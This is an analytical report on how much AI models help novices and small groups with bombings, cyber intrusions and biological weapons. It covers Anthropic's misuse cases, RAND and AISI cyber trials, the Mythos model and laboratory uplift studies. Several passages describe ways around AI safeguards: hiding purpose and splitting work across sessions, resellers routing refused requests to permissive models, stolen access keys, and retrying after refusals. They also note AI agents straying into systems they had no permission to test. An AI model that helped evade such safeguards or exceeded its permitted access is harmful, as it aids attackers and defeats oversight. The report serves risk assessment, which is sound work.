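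In May, Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying chemicals for the bomb. The FBI told the court that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Park died in custody before trial, so no jury heard that evidence. In both cases investigators could show that the bomber consulted AI, but not that the attack would have failed without it.

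Organised groups also appear to have used AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and said Islamic State members had trained them in person. These uses go well beyond making propaganda, but interviews with former fighters can't establish how many people died as a result.

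The most ambitious weapons case came from northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls. Anthropic found a small team using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team assigned different Claude instances to coding, research and review. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but others got through, partly because the team hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions.

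The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The company doesn't say who they worked for, but a Houthi team would probably count as non-state under the United Nations definition, since most countries don't recognise the Houthis as Yemen's government. The team already had hardware and some expertise, and used AI in place of the programmers they lacked. They had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so banning their accounts didn't necessarily stop the project.

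### Biological research that worried Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The company withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim that they intended harm.

The first case began when a safeguard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. They would normally have reached Claude through a reseller that hid its users' locations. The reseller later began sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, a practice known as safety arbitrage that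 had mostly been a theoretical concern.

Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A stronger model took about an hour to draft a third user's entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins that could have medical or harmful uses.

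Most of these researchers had links to governments, so the cases are weak evidence about terrorists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, an outside reviewer, who called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". His description goes further than Anthropic's published evidence, which shows secretive research on dangerous subjects but no weapon or plan to use one. When the company reviewed a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

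The scientists could also have done much of this work without AI. They had laboratories, colleagues and access to research material, so AI's effect on a novice could be very different.

### What companies can't see

A company that runs an AI model can investigate its own users, but it can't see what they ask elsewhere. Its own records also have gaps. The virology reseller used a service that didn't retain conversations, and the French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month through access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which can make the activity look like the customers' own.

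Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to detect. The agents in the PaperCut campaign used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. GreyNoise discovered the agents from their attacks. If someone used an open model only to plan a poisoning, there might be no network traffic to notice.

Careless attackers are also easier to detect. The invented severity score helped Google recognise AI's role in the May exploit, but a careful criminal could have deleted it. Anthropic says it published notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. This probably gives too much attention to dramatic break-ins and too little to routine fraud, which Anterola and colleagues expect to cause most of the extra cyber harm. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish, because security firms sell protection and AI developers want to show that they catch misuse. This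 is a reason to give more weight to cases that police or a second company confirmed, though it doesn't make the others false.

For biology, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Only about 20 months have passed since o3 matched the virologists. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the lower forecast from the experts in Williams and colleagues' study, the chance of seeing none in 20 months would be about 99.5%. At their higher forecast of 1.5%, it would be about 97.5%, and even at a yearly risk of 10% it would be 84%.

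Failed attempts would be more informative because they should be more common than successes, but they can also go unnoticed. When Aum sprayed anthrax in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but investigators learned that the cause was anthrax only after the subway attack two years later.

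## How much does AI help unskilled or small groups break into computer systems?

AI agents can now do most of the technical work of a break-in by themselves, at least on test networks that nobody is defending. These agents matter more for unskilled attackers than the chatbots of 2025, which gave novices little measurable help. But most of the evidence comes from tests of models working alone. Researchers have run few controlled trials with people, so there is little evidence of how much AI adds to what a particular attacker could already do.

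### Stages of an intrusion and ways to test them

In an intrusion, the attacker usually looks for a system with a weakness, gets in, gains more control over that first machine, and moves through the network to the machines that hold something valuable. The attacker then steals it, locks files or commits sabotage. A criminal also has to collect the money and avoid arrest, which tests of AI models don't cover.

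Researchers measure AI's ability in four main ways.

| Test | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge ("capture the flag") | A person or model attacks a prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text | Choosing a victim, staying unnoticed and, often, long plans |
| Cyber range | A model works through a simulated network and has to link many steps | Usually, defenders who respond to the attack |
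| Search for real flaws | A model looks for weaknesses in software that people actually use | Getting into a particular victim's network |
| Trial with people | Researchers compare people who have AI with people who don't | Criminal motives, months of practice, and any model released after the trial |

Of these, only the last measures uplift. The others can overstate it, because a passive network is easier to attack than one with an alert security team. They can also understate it, because a model working alone may do worse than the same model with a person who notices when it is stuck.

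### Trials with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial, run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned it to study attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants tried three chains of linked challenges. Half had access to leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

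Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the differences in the trial were not statistically significant, but AI may still have helped, because the trial could only have detected a large effect. If about half the participants had succeeded, even a comparison of all 157 could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 points or more. Each skill group had fewer people, so the difference within a group would have had to be larger.

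AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going. Some who got further but still failed might have learned enough to succeed with more practice. Safeguards slowed the participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more further requests to get past the refusal.

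The trial was out of date within months. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, whereas participants in the original trial had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions containing no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze.

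Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is probably right for these challenges, but no novices took part in the second study. A novice attacking a real company would also have to find a suitable target and tell whether the agent had succeeded. Even so, the original chatbot result is weaker evidence about today's risk, because a person using an agent no longer has to understand and carry out the advice.

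Skilled people may gain more than novices when the work is open-ended. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for eight hours of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. People with AI found more real weaknesses, and more of them got results on the internal network, but someone without AI had the highest individual score.

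The same agent, working alone on the same network for the same length of time, did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. So in that study, a person and a model together could do things the model could not do alone. The people using AI also strayed much more often into systems they had no permission to test, which is a serious problem for a professional tester but hardly one for a criminal.

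Competition results also suggest that experienced hackers benefit more. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in another of the company's competitions used agents. But the teams chose whether to use AI, whereas RAND assigned it at random, so the best teams may simply have adopted it first.

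There is very little other research on complete beginners. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework on competition challenges. A single case can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how much AI helps beginners in general.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the model that alarmed governments in 2026. It found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology firms, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

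*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Glasswing as "differential access", which means giving defenders a powerful tool before attackers can get it. The programme included up to $100 million in credits to run the model. The programme's value depends on how long the head start lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. An attacker needs both skills to use a new flaw, but if the flaw is already public, the attacker needs only an exploit and a victim who hasn't installed the patch.

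Epoch combined about fifteen exploitation tests into one score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but newer and harder tests showed a clear gap between the two models. Some of the earlier confusion arose because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker early version of Mythos.

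The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

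However, the partners were also spending far more on searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already scanned its code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

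The jump in exploitation probably matters more for criminals. Many systems have publicly known flaws that nobody has patched, and a gang with a model that can turn those flaws into working attacks doesn't need to discover new ones.

### Finding new flaws in real software

Later models have improved at discovery too. The AI security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved 30% of the medium challenges, up from 15%, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Some challenges also involve flaws that are already known.

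The cost of finding flaws also seems to be falling quickly. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security vendor Xint, describes asking ordinary, publicly available models to find one critical flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. No model could find it in May. One found it in July for $43, and another found it in September for $4. The test covered a single flaw, and Xint sells a product that does this kind of search, so the exact rate of decline means little. Still, the result suggests that a lone attacker can afford work that recently required a specialist.

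### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's ranges are better evidence about complete attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The table combines AISI's results with press accounts of them.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
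| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If failing has little consequence, an attacker with a 3 in 10 chance of success per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a live network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the second attempt harder.

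AISI meant its Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike on The Last Ones, nobody deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find their own route to administrator control of a fictional company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

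*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The extortionist who attacked 17 organisations in 2025 mostly demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, enough to pay for more than 400 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about one time in twenty.

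There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to a real company:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore shows little about getting in from outside.
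- The network was small, and it had no cloud services or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

AISI regards its test result as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might improve it. The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber risk. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer requests only to approved security professionals, and still monitors how they use it.

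Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents were not misuse, but they show that many real systems are easier to enter than Zero Energy.

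### How fast is the ability growing?

AISI estimates the pace from a large set of isolated tasks. It times human experts on over a third of them, and experts estimate how long the rest would take. It then estimates the longest task, measured in expert time, that a model can finish with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

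AISI's method can no longer fully measure what the newest models can do. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so they don't show where its limit lies. AISI also restricts each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models fairly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times that many. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether the recent jumps mark a new, faster trend.

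Cybercrime does not necessarily double as quickly as the length of task that AI models can complete. Task length matters most when technical work limits what an attacker can do. A gang that already breaks into more companies than it can extort would gain less from a model that can work for twice as long.

### How long do restrictions last?

Restricting one closed model delays attackers only until another company matches it or a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model. Another company can catch up very quickly. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good on some of its tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so it did not give criminals the same ability without safeguards.

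Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but the delay is getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each new open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well and compares their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on isolated tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

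The longer figure is more relevant to complete attacks, though AISI has fewer ranges than isolated tasks and trusts that comparison less. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse still on The Last Ones, falling short of a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have reached its April level between August and November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safety documentation OpenAI published on 17 November, the same calculation gives mid-March to mid-June 2027. These dates are rough guesses. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, and a developer could also withhold the weights of a model that did.

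The calculation is more certain for less advanced abilities. RAND's agent solved all its challenges with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's isolated tasks. By the summer of 2026, a person could therefore probably use a downloadable model to solve the challenges that most of RAND's participants failed.

Safeguards and cost would do little to stop unskilled or small groups. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro doesn't get as far as the others, though, so it isn't necessarily the best value.

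### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have some advantages. They have their own source code, which an outside attacker may not, and can search it for flaws before they release a program. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the patch, no attacker can use that flaw against them. AI can help with the search. When AISI tried several models on its own live systems, the models found critical flaws that its staff had missed, and the staff then fixed them.

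Searching for flaws with AI also creates work for people. The method that produced the most reports of serious flaws in AISI's test was the least reliable, and an engineer found that many of the reported problems were minor or impossible to exploit. *When AI leaves the lab*, the British government's account of trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, stresses the work that remains after a flaw is found. People still had to decide which fixes mattered most, review them and get them into the normal patching process.

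An attacker can skip most of that work, because a failed exploit usually costs a criminal a few dollars, whereas a faulty patch could cut off access to a hospital's records. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI-assisted attacks would probably increase because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The dispute is largely about how fast organisations patch, because attackers can study each new patch to find the flaw it fixes. If a school installs patches after 14 days and attackers need ten days to work out an exploit, the school is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to four hours, roughly what the PaperCut attacker needed, the school is exposed for almost the whole 14 days. Better AI for finding flaws wouldn't help this school, and it might make things worse because software makers would issue more patches for attackers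 to study.

An organisation that patches within hours, by contrast, would benefit from every flaw that software makers found first and would give attackers little time to use it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch this quickly and to expose fewer systems to the internet. Large cloud companies can probably do so, but many schools, small businesses and local hospitals can't, and a criminal group can choose to attack them.

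The record so far fits both sides of the argument. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise along with the number of patches. Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool in a break-in at the European Commission.

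That rise may not mean more attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. This supports the view that AI mostly helps existing attackers do more, and gives less support to the fear of many new unskilled hackers.

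Epoch AI thinks that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. RAND and AISI now both want evaluations with active defenders, which would show whether the agents that beat Zero Energy can also avoid being caught.

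## How much does AI help a novice towards a biological weapon?

AI models make novices much better at answering written biology questions, but in the largest laboratory trial they did not significantly help novices finish the practical work. That trial tested models from mid-2025, and researchers have not yet published a comparable one with the stronger models of late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as if they could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon.

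### Why information isn't enough

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, the practical skill to work with them, a way to produce enough of the agent without spoiling it, and a way to expose people to it. An attacker who fails at any of these has no weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths.

A chatbot helps a novice most directly with information. It can explain a scientific paper, organize scattered facts and answer follow-up questions. It can't supply controlled materials, and production and delivery raise problems that published papers may not cover, because a method that works in a small dish can fail at a larger scale. Production and delivery are smaller barriers for a contagious disease, which multiplies and spreads by itself.

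Researchers disagree most about hands-on skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or keeping a sample free of contamination, which students usually learn by working beside someone experienced. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, says that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. But a model that can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment might replace part of a supervisor's job, a possibility that experiments would need to test.

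### Chatbots and biological design tools

A chatbot may help a beginner catch up with what specialists already know. Biological design tools mainly help specialists, who may use them to make something that doesn't exist in nature. Beginners get little from a design tool by itself, because they wouldn't know what to ask for, how to judge the output or how to make it in a laboratory.

Scientists have already used AI design tools to create viruses. *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes viruses that infect bacteria but not people and could treat infections that resist other treatments. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, sees such work as a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a dangerous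 version. The experiments are good evidence of what experts can do with these tools, but almost no evidence of what novices can do.

The division between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the British research group GovAI, points out that AI agents can now run some design tools themselves, whereas earlier chatbots could only explain how to use them. This opens the tools to more people and lets experts test many more designs. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise warns that these technologies reduce the expertise, time and cost needed to design or make a biological weapon. In both accounts, people still have to do most of the physical work, though GovAI expects that laboratories may eventually automate more of it.

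### The largest laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on hands-on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

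The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They all received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but were not taught any biology or told which materials to use. Those with AI could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

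The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The cell, DNA assembly and virus production tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered completion of those three as their main outcome before the trial began. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

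| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

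The interval is so wide because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. In its own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research organisation Active Site interprets the result in much the same way.

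### Signs of a smaller effect

The other results suggest that AI may help a little. The clearest evidence is from cell culture, which means keeping cells alive. Across all participants, the difference between people with and without AI just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met that standard among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), although comparing only the people who stayed is less reliable than comparing everyone. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it.

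The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people start the work and get further before failing, which might have led to more successes in a longer trial.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Of the participants without AI, 6.6% succeeded, so this would mean a success rate of about 9% with AI, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

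Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but they became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping. Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to follow in text.

The trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home, ask a friend for advice or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do.

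### Other laboratory studies

In the Los Alamos pilot, employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. The results slightly favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about ten participants, the pilot was very unlikely to find a significant difference. It was mainly useful for showing how long such studies take to plan and run.

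Britain's AI Security Institute reported more worrying results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for a difficult virology task. The institute checked whether the procedures were feasible in a laboratory, which makes this stronger evidence than a score from a written test. It also found that novices could succeed at difficult practical tasks with a model's help.

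These findings are compatible with the American trial, because writing a workable procedure is different from carrying it out, and some of Hong and colleagues' novices also succeeded at difficult tasks, with and without AI. The institute describes its practical work only briefly, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the novices' success.

### Plans and problems on a computer

AI helps novices most with tasks that require no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

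*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% with AI. Most answers were still wrong, and someone planning a real project would need many right answers in a row. The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. A simpler interface or more practice could help them get more of it, even if the models didn't improve.

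In other trials, people wrote plans for an attack. RAND ran the best-known early one and published it in January 2024. Small teams spent several weeks planning a large biological attack, some with one of two AI models and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams using one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored slightly lower. The models dated from 2023 and refused some requests, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

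OpenAI published its own trial in the same month, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Later planning trials found that AI helped more. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. In an earlier round, Anthropic had found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. After testing Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out meaningful help, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In another trial that year, PhD-level biologists scored nearly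 twice as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

Graders can reward a plan for being complete and well organised without knowing whether it would work. This is a serious weakness, because language models are especially good at completeness and organisation.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Tests of expert knowledge are the cheapest evidence to gather, but they are the least like a real attack. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the testing of a new AI model, the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

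Scores from different developers aren't always comparable. In the version the Beam report describes, 172 of the 279 questions need images, so a developer that tests only text uses fewer than half of the full set. Comparing a model's score with the experts' score is also complicated, because each virologist answered only questions in their own specialism.

Models have kept improving on the test. o3 scored about 0.44 in April 2025, twice the expert average of 0.221. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, while its earlier Mythos 5 scored 0.59. A change in how Anthropic ran the test moved some scores by up to 0.04, more than the difference between those two models, so the test no longer distinguishes its recent models very well.

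### How can the scores be so high and the uplift so low?

How much AI helps a novice depends partly on how they phrase their questions. The experts who wrote the test know the right terms and include the details that matter, but a beginner may not realise which details those are. Beginners are also worse at spotting a bad answer, and a single one can delay them by a week.

Hong and colleagues found that the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Using AI more didn't predict success at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although many of the test's questions depend on images.

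Help with one stage of a multi-stage process also has a limited effect on overall success. If AI had raised the success rate for growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8%, as the trial suggests, and had changed nothing else, the completion rate for all three core tasks would have risen only from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial would need several thousand people in each group to reliably detect a change that small.

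### Does a mid-2025 result still apply?

AI agents made the results of RAND's trial of novice hackers outdated within months, but the biology result should stay valid for longer. An agent can design an experiment and interpret the results, but a person still has to handle the samples, and the biology trial suggests that many people fail at that step.

Some obstacles were faults in the models, however, and those are the easiest to fix. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes when analysing sequences and writing procedures. If wrong answers held the AI group back on the DNA task, a model from late 2026 might well have raised the group's success rate. People are also more used to working with AI than they were in the summer of 2025. Forecasters expected only a small improvement in a 2026 repeat of the study, but many had badly overestimated the first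 result.

A typical novice probably gets more help from AI now than the trial found, but how much more is unknown. About 95% of the novices with AI failed in a well-stocked laboratory, so it would take a surprisingly large change to make most novices succeed.

People with some training may matter more than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure of catastrophic risk and that researchers should study experts. Trained people can ask better questions and catch mistakes, and they may already have access to a laboratory. The planning trials support this view, but there seems to be no published randomised trial of how AI affects experts' practical work. But novices far outnumber virologists, so even a tiny success rate among them could matter, though very few would want to try.

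### How Anthropic decides

AI companies have to decide on a model's release before anyone can run an eight-week trial of it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

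Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it admits that nobody can be fully confident about this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model above the lower threshold and below the higher one. The company filters conversations in real time, restricts who can get an exemption, pays people who find flaws in its safeguards, and protects the model from theft. It thinks these measures make the risk of a catastrophe low but not negligible.

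The higher threshold, CB-2, has been harder to apply. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

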